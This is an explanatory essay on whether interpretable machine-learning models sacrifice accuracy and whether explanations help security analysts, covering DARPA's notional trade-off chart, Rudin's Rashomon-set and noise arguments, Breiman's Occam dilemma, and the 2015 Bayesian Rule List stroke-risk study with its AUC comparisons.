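# Whether interpretable models cost accuracy, and whether interpretability helps security analysts perform better

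## The two claims and the terms they use

Organizations use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past examples, to find signs of attack in the logins, emails and files that pass through their systems. People then check what the models flag. Two claims about these models often appear together. The first is that a model people can understand need not be less accurate than one they can't. The second is that people who see why a model flagged something will make better decisions about it and learn from the explanation.

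An alert might begin with a night-time login to an employee's account from a country where the employee has never worked, on a laptop new to the company. A model gives the login a score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an alert appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst has a few minutes to dismiss it or escalate it to a colleague for a full investigation. If the analyst dismisses a real intrusion, the intruder keeps access to the account, while escalating a login by an employee on holiday takes up an hour of the colleague's time and delays work on other alerts.

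The belief about models, or the accuracy claim, concerns the login's score of 0.80 and whether a short list of rules could have scored this login, and thousands like it, as accurately as a model that nobody can follow. The belief about people, or the decision claim, concerns whether seeing the reasons behind the score helps the analyst choose better. Researchers can settle the accuracy claim with a computer and many old logins, but they have to watch people decide to settle the decision claim.

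### The terms, applied to one alert

The analyst works in a *security operations center* (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems and investigates alerts. A bank's SOC may keep people on shift all night to check logins like this one. The analyst's task here is *alert triage*, deciding which alerts are real and urgent and which the team can dismiss.

The login record is *tabular data*, which is data in rows and columns where each column already has a meaning, such as country, hour, device age or number of failed attempts. The raw bytes of a suspicious program are not tabular in this sense, because byte 4,017 means nothing by itself.

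An *interpretable model* is a model whose own computation a person can read and follow. For example, a model might score a login 0.80 if the country and device are both new, otherwise 0.60 if there were more than five failed attempts, and otherwise 0.02. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) gives a strict test, under which a person must be able to take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A list of four thousand login rules is too long to pass, even if each rule is in plain English, so a rule-based model is not always interpretable. Lipton also points out that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree.

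A *black-box model* is one whose computation is too complex or too secret for a person to follow (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Five hundred decision trees voting on the login are too complex to follow. A vendor's risk score is also a black box if the vendor keeps the formula secret, even if the formula has only three terms.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, an analyst might see "new country, new device" under an alert, written by a second program that has probed the model. Lipton notes that such an explanation does not reduce predictive performance, because it leaves the black box unchanged. This considerably narrows the accuracy claim. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) argues that accuracy and interpretability trade off only when none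 of the accurate models is interpretable, and that many explanation methods do not restrict the choice of model at all. Rudin argues that a useful post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the black box, because an explanation that matched it in every case would make the black box unnecessary.

*Feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that scores how much each input raised or lowered the output. For the login, the scores might be 0.45 for the country and 0.25 for the device. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two dominant methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs around one case and takes the scores from that model. SHAP scores the inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

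SHAP values for two inputs can be calculated by hand. Suppose the model's score is 0.10 with both inputs left out, 0.40 with the country alone, 0.20 with the device alone and 0.80 with both. The country adds 0.30 if it enters first and 0.60 if it enters second, so its attribution is the average, 0.45. The device adds 0.10 or 0.40, which averages to 0.25. The two attributions sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.10 and 0.80. But 0.30 of that difference came from the combination of new country and new device, and the analyst can't see this from the two attributions. The interpretable rule above includes the combination explicitly.

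The last term, *AUC*, measures how well a model predicts. Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is misleading when attacks are rare. If 10 logins in 10,000 are hostile, a model that labels every login harmless is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore often report AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.90 means that a random hostile login scores higher than a random harmless one 90% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking, and the number of false alarms that reach analysts also depends on the score at which the SOC sets its alarm.

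### Why one claim can hold without the other

A readable model can be as accurate as its rival without its readability helping anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw it as a black box. The two-feature and eight-feature versions were almost equally accurate and gave identical rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

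People who saw the clear two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so it was more readable. They did not follow its predictions more closely, though most would have gained by doing so. The model also priced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected that price *less* than people with the black box. The researchers suspected information overload, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a text that pointed out the odd layout. Among those participants, the difference essentially disappeared. These were laypeople pricing apartments, so the result does not transfer directly to a SOC, but it does show that a more readable model is not necessarily more useful.

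The opposite case exists too. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave workers at a Siemens factory 200 product images each and asked them to reject the defective ones. Every worker saw a quality score from a black-box model. One group also saw a heatmap, a post-hoc explanation that marked where the defect seemed to be. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good products passed and the share of bad ones caught, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without it.

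The same researchers repeated the design with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays, and balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% without heatmaps to 83.8% with them. The gain here came from following the model when it was right. When it was wrong, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it less often, 50.8% of the time against 57.7% for those without. Neither experiment made the underlying models more readable. A heatmap does point to a spot the person can check at once by looking, an advantage that a login alert may lack.

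### Where the assumed trade-off comes from

Many people assume that the accuracy claim is false and that more readable models make more errors. Both sides of the argument keep reproducing a picture of this tradeoff that comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals issued on 10 August, asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability: the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate.

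The chart appeared a day later in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the program manager's briefing slides for prospective applicants. Rudin attributes it to the call, but it is not among the call's six captioned figures. The chart plots families of techniques by prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Neural networks are high on accuracy and low on explainability, and decision trees are the reverse. The axes have no scale, the points are not based on a data set, and the slide includes the word "notional".

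DARPA used the chart to argue for new research into techniques that were more explainable and still performed well, not to report a finding. The call's list of promising directions included the rule lists that Letham, Rudin and colleagues had published in 2015, though DARPA said such models might perform less than optimally.

DARPA's later accounts of the chart kept the caveat. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, called it a notional graph and softened the claim to say that there "seems to be" a tension. Turek's 2021 retrospective on the program, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still had "notional" on the slide. Others used the curve as a general picture of the field. A long survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges* (2019), includes its own version, described as a "tentative representation",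 in the same section that rejects the trade-off for well-structured data with good features. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, traced the chart to a DARPA presentation and noted that nobody had yet formally studied the loss in statistical performance from requiring interpretability.

Rudin was blunter, writing in 2018 that the figure did not come from any data and that its axes have no specific meaning. It is also unclear which algorithms a fair version would compare, since a 1984 decision-tree method would be an odd choice to represent interpretable models against the deep learning of 2018. In her 2021 slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin called the figure "phony baloney". She seems right that the figure is not evidence of a trade-off, but that does not show that the trade-off is absent.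 Her argument for its absence is separate and concerns tables with meaningful columns.

DARPA's call also describes a user much like the SOC analyst. Its first example is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and needs to understand why it picked out certain activity for investigation. DARPA added that such algorithms often produce false alarms, which the analyst must prune, and that good explanations "would greatly help". This analyst works with video and other media, not network defense, but the task is close to alert triage. DARPA thus assumed that the accuracy claim is false and stated the decision claim confidently.

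### What would count as evidence

Researchers test the accuracy claim by training an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same past cases, then comparing their errors on cases that neither was trained on. Equal error supports the claim, but it is weak evidence unless the black-box model is a good one.

Rudin gives an example from a contest on about 10,000 loan applicants. The best black-box models reached an accuracy of 73% and an AUC of 0.80. An interpretable model by Rudin's team, which added up ten subscores, reached 73.8% and 0.806. IBM's entry, which reduced the decision to six questions, won first prize. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 71.8%, but its AUC was 0.62, so it ranked the applicants far less well. The comparison comes from one of the competing teams and covers a single data set. It does show what form the evidence has to take, and that the conclusion can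 depend on which error measure and which interpretable model people choose.

Testing the decision claim requires comparing analysts who see a model's prediction and an explanation with analysts who see only the prediction. The second group is called an *AI-only control*. Without it, a benefit from the prediction can be mistaken for a benefit from the explanation. Suppose analysts judge 70% of alerts correctly unaided, 80% with the model's score, and 80% with the score plus an explanation. Comparing the first and third groups would show a ten-point gain, but the explanation contributed none of it. The apartment experiments had the same pattern of results. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, and seeing the model's internals brought no further improvement.

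DARPA built such a control into its program. Gunning and Aha list a condition in which people use the explainable system with its explanations switched off, alongside conditions with full and partial explanations. They also list a separate baseline in which people use a state-of-the-art system that does not provide explanations. Its predictions may be better or worse than the explainable system's, so a comparison with that baseline mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of different predictions. Only the switched-off version holds the predictions fixed. The choice of comparison matters. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments that compared explained AI with no help or with AI-only support. On average, people performed better with explained AI than with no help, but explanations added little to AI-only support.

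An experiment's result also depends on what it measures. Asking people whether they like an explanation, or having them guess the model's next output, is easier than having them make real decisions. In the experiments of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants preferred and trusted explanations that gave a rule, but they caught more of the AI's errors with explanations that gave examples. Turek reported a similar result from DARPA's studies, which had 12,700 participants in total. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and the effort of reading them could hinder users.

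Testing whether analysts learn from explanations requires a further experiment, since an analyst can do well with an explanation on the screen and remember nothing the next day. Experimenters have to take the model away, give new alerts to analysts who had seen explanations and to analysts who had seen only scores, and compare the two groups.

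## Why a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one

The models a person can read are a subset of all the models a team could train to score logins. With unlimited data, the best readable model can therefore at most tie with the best model overall, however "readable" is defined. The size of any difference doesn't follow from this, and no team has unlimited data.

With limited data, a team picks the model that makes the fewest errors on past logins. That model may have fitted accidents of the sample, which is called *overfitting*. The more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that a bad one looks good by luck. A standard bound gives a sense of the size of this effect. For a class of N models and n past cases, there is a 95% chance that every model's error on those cases is within

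√((ln N + ln 40) / 2n)

of its true error. With 10,000 logins, this comes to 3 percentage points for a class of a million models and almost 11 points for a class of 10^100 models. The bound is a worst case, and real gaps are usually smaller.

Restricting the choice to readable models can therefore either raise or lower accuracy. Suppose the best model of any kind errs on 8% of logins and the best short rule list errs on 9%. If overfitting adds 3 points to the complex model's error and 1 point to the rule list's, the rule list is more accurate, with 10% error against 11%. With a hundred times as many training logins, overfitting might shrink to a tenth of that, and the complex model would be more accurate, with 8.3% error against 9.1%. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy formalized this idea by modeling interpretability as a requirement that the learner minimize training error among readable models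 only. In their analysis, there is a trade-off only if this restriction raises the error of the model the learner ends up with.

### Rudin's case from experience

In the article that criticized DARPA's chart, Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. She wrote that on tables with meaningful columns, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than rule lists or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 inputs. A list of three rules is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses.

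Rudin's other argument comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then fixing those errors. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalled that her first black-box model had suggested repairs that made no sense, and that power engineers could help troubleshoot the simple models. This experience is a good reason to doubt comparisons on fixed data, but it is one project as its researcher remembers it, and no parallel team tried to clean the same data with a black box.

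Rudin also told AIhub that she had trouble convincing people with experiments, so she looked for a proof.

### Many good models

The theory starts from the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is almost as low as the best one's. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, which they published in 2022 as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define it for a class of models F and a margin θ:

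R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(g) + θ }

Here L(f) is the training error of model f, and g is the model in F with the lowest training error. If g misclassifies 8% of logins and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 9%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of F in the set.

The name "Rashomon" comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used it for cases where many different models describe the same data about equally well. One of his examples is choosing the best 5 of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starts, and got 32 distinct solutions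 with about equal test error.

The loan data from the contest described earlier show the same pattern. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of model on these data and found test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. The models relied on different columns. Scrambling one column, an external risk estimate, raised the error of boosted trees, which are many small trees that correct one another, by 18%, but that of logistic regression by only 2%. This complicates the decision claim a little, because an analyst who reads one good model learns why that model flagged a login, but an equally good model might have flagged it for other reasons.

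### From many good models to a simple one

If a class contains many good models, some of them may be simple. The easiest version of this argument treats the simple models as a random sample from the complex class. Suppose the class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved that if the simple class is a random sample of 526 models, there is at least a 99% chance that its best training error is close to the lowest true error in the whole class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models. The researchers call this setup artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

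Their more realistic argument assumes that every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, which makes similar predictions, and that a small change in predictions changes the error only slightly. Suppose the set is packed with as many non-overlapping balls as possible, each centered on a complex model and wide enough to include a simple neighbor. Because the balls don't overlap, the set must contain at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set has room for more balls, so it is guaranteed to contain more simple models under these assumptions.

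These theorems depend heavily on the assumption of close neighbors. If the best complex model has a simple neighbor that predicts almost the same thing, then a simple and nearly as accurate model exists, whatever the size of the set. A large set only adds more such models. "Simple" in these theorems means belonging to a smaller or less flexible class, and a model in that class need not be readable. For instance, a function with only ten different values can match any score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, but the regions where it takes those values may have such odd shapes that nobody could follow it.

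The researchers say most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data. They therefore ran five standard algorithms on 38 public data sets, with a margin of 5 points, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5 points of each other on the training data, and their results held up on new data. This is a correlation, and the algorithms also performed similarly on some data sets where the measured ratio was small.

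The "large" ratios were also large only by comparison, at around 10^-37 or 10^-38 percent, while the small ones were 10^-40 percent or less. At 10^-37 percent, a random sample would need roughly 5 × 10^39 models to have a 99% chance of including a good one, but there are only about 3 × 10^11 trees with three levels of splits on 20 yes/no columns. So if a shallow tree does well on such data, it is because shallow trees are much better than random members of the class, and the theorem about random samples can't explain its accuracy.

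The 5-point margin is also wide for security work. Under it, a detector that classifies about 91% of logins correctly counts as nearly equal to one that classifies about 96% correctly, even though the first makes more than twice as many errors. But the researchers varied the margin and found that their results were not sensitive to it.

### What noise does

Rudin and her co-authors think noise is a main reason why large Rashomon sets are common. They use "noise" to mean that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two logins can match in every column even though one comes from an intruder and the other from an employee on holiday.

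A small calculation shows one effect of noise. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the true labels, and then a share r of the labels flips at random. The model gets credit where it was right and the label stayed the same, and also where it was wrong and the label flipped. Its measured accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − 2r)a

The gap between any two models therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2r. For two models that are right on 95% and 90% of the true labels:

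| Share of labels flipped | Complex model | Simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 77% | 74% | 3 points |
| 0.3 | 68% | 66% | 2 points |

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If each model is tested on a separate sample, detecting the gap takes about 7 times as many cases at r = 0.2 and 20 times as many at r = 0.3.

Whether the small accuracy gap is real depends on where the noise comes from. If analysts recorded wrong verdicts on old alerts, the test understates how many more real intrusions the complex model catches. If the outcome itself is partly random, as when a borrower unexpectedly loses a job and defaults, the labels are correct and the small gap is real.

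This is a simpler effect than the one in the papers, because it involves no overfitting and leaves the better model ahead. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a path with four steps:

1. Noise raises the variance of a model's errors. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per case. After 20% of the labels flip, it is wrong 26% of the time and the variance is 0.19. The researchers proved this step for uniform random flips and for some other kinds of noise.
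2. Higher variance leads to more overfitting. What they proved is an upper bound on overfitting that rises with the variance. A higher ceiling makes worse overfitting plausible but does not guarantee it.
3. The data scientist notices the overfitting on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models. This is a claim about what people do, and the researchers simulated it. On four data sets, automatic selection chose shallower trees as they added noise.
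4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. They proved this for decision trees, under assumptions about the trees' leaves and the number of useless columns, and they measured it on 19 data sets.

Given the argument about balls, a larger share of good models makes it more likely that an even simpler one is among them. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and kept the class of models fixed, the number of good trees rose on average. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, they proved that noise in the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio. They acknowledge that the general link between noise and larger sets of good models rests mostly on experiments.

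This argument for simple models depends on data being scarce. The main term in the bound on overfitting shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts it to about a tenth. A SOC with millions of labeled logins has a lower risk of overfitting than a hospital with a few hundred patients, so it has less need for a simple model to limit that risk.

*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much simpler the best model becomes as label noise increases. It considers learners that minimize the error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as each leaf of a tree. Flipping a share r of the labels shrinks every difference in error by a factor of 1 − 2r, as in the calculation above, but doesn't change the penalty. The best model is therefore the same as it would be with clean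 labels and a penalty of λ/(1 − 2r). At r = 0.25 this effective penalty is 2λ, so an extra leaf has to remove twice as many errors to be worth keeping. In experiments on recidivism and credit data, the best trees had fewer leaves as the noise rose to 30%, much as the formula predicts.

Boner and colleagues also proved that when noise makes the best model simpler, its error on the clean version of the same data goes up. In their experiments, though, accuracy on clean test cases stayed very stable, so the lost leaves had apparently contributed little except overfitting. The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. That probably isn't true of analysts' mistakes, since a stealthy intrusion is easier to miss than a clumsy one. In August 2026 Rudin told AIhub that her students were working on proofs for other kinds of noise.

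### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman drew a different conclusion in the article that named the Rashomon effect. He argued that statisticians who fit one equation shouldn't treat it as nature's mechanism, since many other equations would fit the data equally well. But he also believed that simplicity and accuracy conflict in prediction, which he called the *Occam dilemma*, after the principle that simpler is better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

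Breiman's main evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests, which take a vote among many trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forests made fewer errors on all ten of his data sets. The error rate fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits.

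In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replied that Breiman had compared forests with the wrong simple models. Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 method that builds a tree by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so a poor CART tree does not show that no good tree exists. His other simple models were linear, so a prediction that depended on age had to rise or fall steadily with age. The two disagree partly about what counts as simple. Rudin includes anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as generalized additive models, which look up a score for each input on a learned curve and add up the scores.

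Rudin also cited Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac. In a published comment on Breiman's article, Hoadley wrote that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm.

Her point about CART is logically correct, but she did not rerun Breiman's ten comparisons with better trees. His numbers only partly fit her account of noise. The diabetes and digits results fit it. On the diabetes data, the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time and the single tree was only 1.1 points worse, while on the digits, whose labels are rarely in doubt, the tree was 10.9 points worse. The glass results do not fit as well, because the forest was wrong 22.0% of the time and the tree was still 8.4 points worse. But the glass data set has only 214 samples in six classes, so the high error may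 reflect scarce data more than noise.

Rudin first argued that a trade-off is not inevitable, which a single good counterexample is enough to support. She now makes the stronger claim that there is usually no trade-off. To show that, she needs results from many data sets, because the theorems only describe conditions under which a simple model is sufficient.

### Showing that a simple model exists, and finding it

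Some problems do not have a large Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues note that the set can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. For example, suppose a login is hostile exactly when an odd number of ten yes/no columns are "yes", and all combinations are equally common. A tree that checks nine of the columns does no better than guessing, and a tree that is always right needs 1,024 leaves. Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence, so whether a simple model exists can depend on which kinds of model people consider. A problem with little noise can also have a large Rashomon set. Almost any method does well on a standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, because the classes are so far apart.

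Each problem therefore needs its own check. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and five co-authors, suggests running several very different algorithms and seeing whether they perform alike. If they do, a large set of accurate models is more likely. But in some of the 38 data sets, the algorithms performed alike and the measured set was small, so similar performance is only a hint.

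Rudin and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to get a baseline from black-box models and then try to match it with an interpretable one. If the interpretable model matches the baseline on new data, the size of the Rashomon set no longer matters. A failure to match it is less conclusive, because the search may have missed a good simple model.

Finding the best small tree or rule list can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples of the data, so a team that tries only CART might wrongly conclude that its problem needs a black box. Newer algorithms do much better. One took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for the loan data with about 72% accuracy, close to that of the best black boxes.

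Rudin concedes much of this. She and her colleagues write that interpretable models are easier to check and use but not easier to design. They accept black boxes where a model is always right, where nobody needs reasons for its output, or where an interpretable model isn't practical to build. In her reply to Breiman, she grants that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on problems without noise, and she counts vision and language among them. She told AIhub that black boxes are fine where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, as when a doctor fixes the outline of an organ on a scan.

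By her criterion, the theory supports simple models more strongly in some security tasks than in others. A dozen columns of data about a login often leave real doubt about who is behind it, which makes the login's label noisy. A file's bytes largely determine what the program can do, so its label has less of this noise, and a complex model can gain more accuracy over a simple one.

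## The 2015 rule-list study of stroke risk

*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents a readable model of stroke risk and compares it with black-box models on the same patients. The model is a *rule list*, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction.

The patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Doctors already had a readable model for estimating their risk, the CHADS2 score. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. A later version, CHA2DS2-VASc, adds vascular disease, ages 65 to 74 and female sex. Experts designed both scores by hand. Letham, Rudin and colleagues noted in *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model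 Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, a preliminary 2013 version of the study, that CHADS2 was based on only 1,733 patients, 94 of whom had a stroke. They wanted a model about as short as CHADS2 but learned from far more data.

### How the method builds a list

The method, Bayesian Rule Lists, starts by collecting conditions that are common in the patients' records, such as "hemiplegia and over 60". The stroke data had more than 4,100 factors, which can form over 8 million pairs. Letham and colleagues allowed at most two factors per condition and set a minimum frequency of 10%, which left about 2,200 candidate conditions. The method then only has to choose some of these candidates and put them in order.

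Each possible list d then gets a *prior*, a probability that does not depend on who had a stroke:

p(d) = p(m) × p(c₁)p(a₁) × … × p(cₘ)p(aₘ)

Here m is the number of rules before the final "else" line, cⱼ is the number of factors in rule j, and aⱼ is the rule's condition. The probability of m is proportional to λᵐ/m!, and that of c to ηᶜ/c!. All unused conditions with the same number of factors are equally likely. The user sets λ to roughly the number of rules wanted and η to the number of factors per rule. For the stroke data, the researchers set λ to 3 and η to 1 to get a list about as complex as CHADS2.

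This prior heavily penalizes every extra rule. With λ = 3, a list length of six rules is half as probable as a length of five. A rule has a 1/3 chance of using two factors, and if there are 2,000 two-factor candidates, each has a 1/2,000 chance of being chosen. Adding a particular two-factor rule as the sixth therefore divides the prior by 2 × 3 × 2,000 = 12,000. The longer list has the higher posterior probability only if it makes the observed strokes more than 12,000 times as probable as the shorter list does.

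The *likelihood* measures how probable a list makes the observed strokes. Say that rule j catches sⱼ patients who had a stroke and hⱼ who did not, counting only patients whom no earlier rule caught. The stroke risk among them is unknown, so the method averages over all possible values of it. The result is called a Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

p(y | d) ∝ product over all lines j of Γ(sⱼ + α) Γ(hⱼ + α) / Γ(sⱼ + hⱼ + 2α)

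The *pseudocount* α has the same effect as adding α imaginary patients with a stroke and α without one to every line. Letham and colleagues set α to 1. Since Γ(n + 1) = n!, each line then contributes sⱼ! hⱼ! / (sⱼ + hⱼ + 1)!.

Suppose there are two groups of 10 patients, with 9 strokes in one and 1 in the other. Under this formula, giving each group its own line makes the data about 320 times as probable as putting all 20 patients on one line. If both groups had 5 strokes, separate lines would make the data only half as probable. With 20 patients in each group and the original proportions, separate lines make the data about 355,000 times as probable, which more than outweighs a 12,000-fold penalty for adding a rule.

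Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a list's *posterior*, up to a constant. There are far too many lists to score them all, so the method samples them by moving from one list to another. At each step, it randomly proposes moving a rule, adding a candidate rule or removing a rule. It accepts the new list with a probability equal to the ratio of the new list's posterior to the current one's, corrected for how often each kind of change is proposed and capped at 1. Sometimes accepting a worse list helps it avoid getting stuck on mediocre ones. In the long run, it visits lists in proportion to their posterior. The researchers ran three such searches from different random starts, discarded the first half of each, and continued until their results were similar, which usually took 50,000 steps.

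Finally, Letham and colleagues picked one list from the thousands of samples. They averaged the number of rules and the number of factors per rule, and chose the most probable list close to both averages. They avoided the most probable list overall because the prior gives short lists so much weight that that list could be much shorter than a typical sample.

Each line's predicted risk comes from its patient counts. If a rule applies to 100 patients and 58 of them had a stroke, the predicted risk is (58 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 59/102, or 57.8%. The added pseudocounts change the prediction more for small groups. If a rule applied to only two patients and both had strokes, the predicted risk would be 75% instead of 100%.

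### The stroke list

The data came from insurance claims to Medicaid, the US public program for people with low incomes. Letham and colleagues selected every patient with atrial fibrillation and at least a year of records both before and after the diagnosis. Of these 12,586 patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The factors were age, sex, and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, each marked as present or absent before the diagnosis.

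One of the resulting lists is below. Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often from a severe stroke, and a transient ischemic attack is a "mini-stroke".

| Line | First condition that applies | Stroke risk within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia, over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8) |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% (44.8–50.7) |
| 3 | Transient ischemic attack | 23.8% (19.5–28.4) |
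| 4 | Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, no infarction | 15.8% (12.2–19.6) |
| 5 | Altered consciousness, over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2) |
| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% (3.9–5.4) |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% (7.9–9.6) |

For example, a 68-year-old woman might have hypertension and an earlier mini-stroke, but no hemiplegia or cerebrovascular disorder on record. Line 3 is the first that applies to her, so her predicted risk is 23.8%. Her hypertension and the later line for patients aged 70 or under do not affect this prediction. CHADS2 would give her three points, one for hypertension and two for the mini-stroke. If she had no mini-stroke, carotid disease or altered consciousness on record, line 6 would apply and her predicted risk would be 4.6%.

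That 4.6% risk applies only to people aged 70 or under who matched none of the first five lines, so a reader has to keep the earlier lines in mind. *No silver bullet*, a paper on explaining interpretable models, gives a more awkward example, a list of five rules over five yes/no inputs. When all five inputs are "yes", the rule that applies names all five, even though the first two are enough to determine the answer. Other rules give the same answer whenever those two are "yes", whatever the last three are, but a person has to work through the whole list to find this out.

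The interval widths also give a rough count of the patients on each line. About three-quarters of them seem to have reached lines 6 and 7, where the only distinction is whether they are over 70. Line 1 covered about 4%, so the 10% minimum frequency probably applied within one outcome group, not to all patients together.

### How it compared

Letham and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the patients into five parts, trained each model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They also ran the comparison separately on the 8,368 women and the 4,218 men. The mean AUCs were:

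| Model | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all sampled lists | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CART decision tree | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 decision tree | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.539 |
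| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |

A support vector machine is a black-box method that here separates the two outcomes with a curved boundary. L1 logistic regression adds a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.

The rule list clearly beat the two decision trees, which supports Rudin's reply to Breiman. CART trailed the random forest by 0.070, while the rule list trailed it by 0.018, so most of CART's gap was due to its own weaknesses rather than to its being readable. Among the men, CART and C5.0 did little better than guessing.

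The lead over CHADS2 is harder to interpret. The rule list was trained on the same Medicaid database that supplied the test patients, while CHADS2 was developed elsewhere and not refitted, which may explain some of the 0.035 difference. Among the men, the lead was only 0.008, well within the variation between folds. CHA2DS2-VASc, a newer extension of CHADS2, did worse than CHADS2. Letham and colleagues suspected that adding up points is a poor model of stroke risk, since in the CHA2DS2-VASc calibration study patients with 8 points had fewer strokes than patients with 7.

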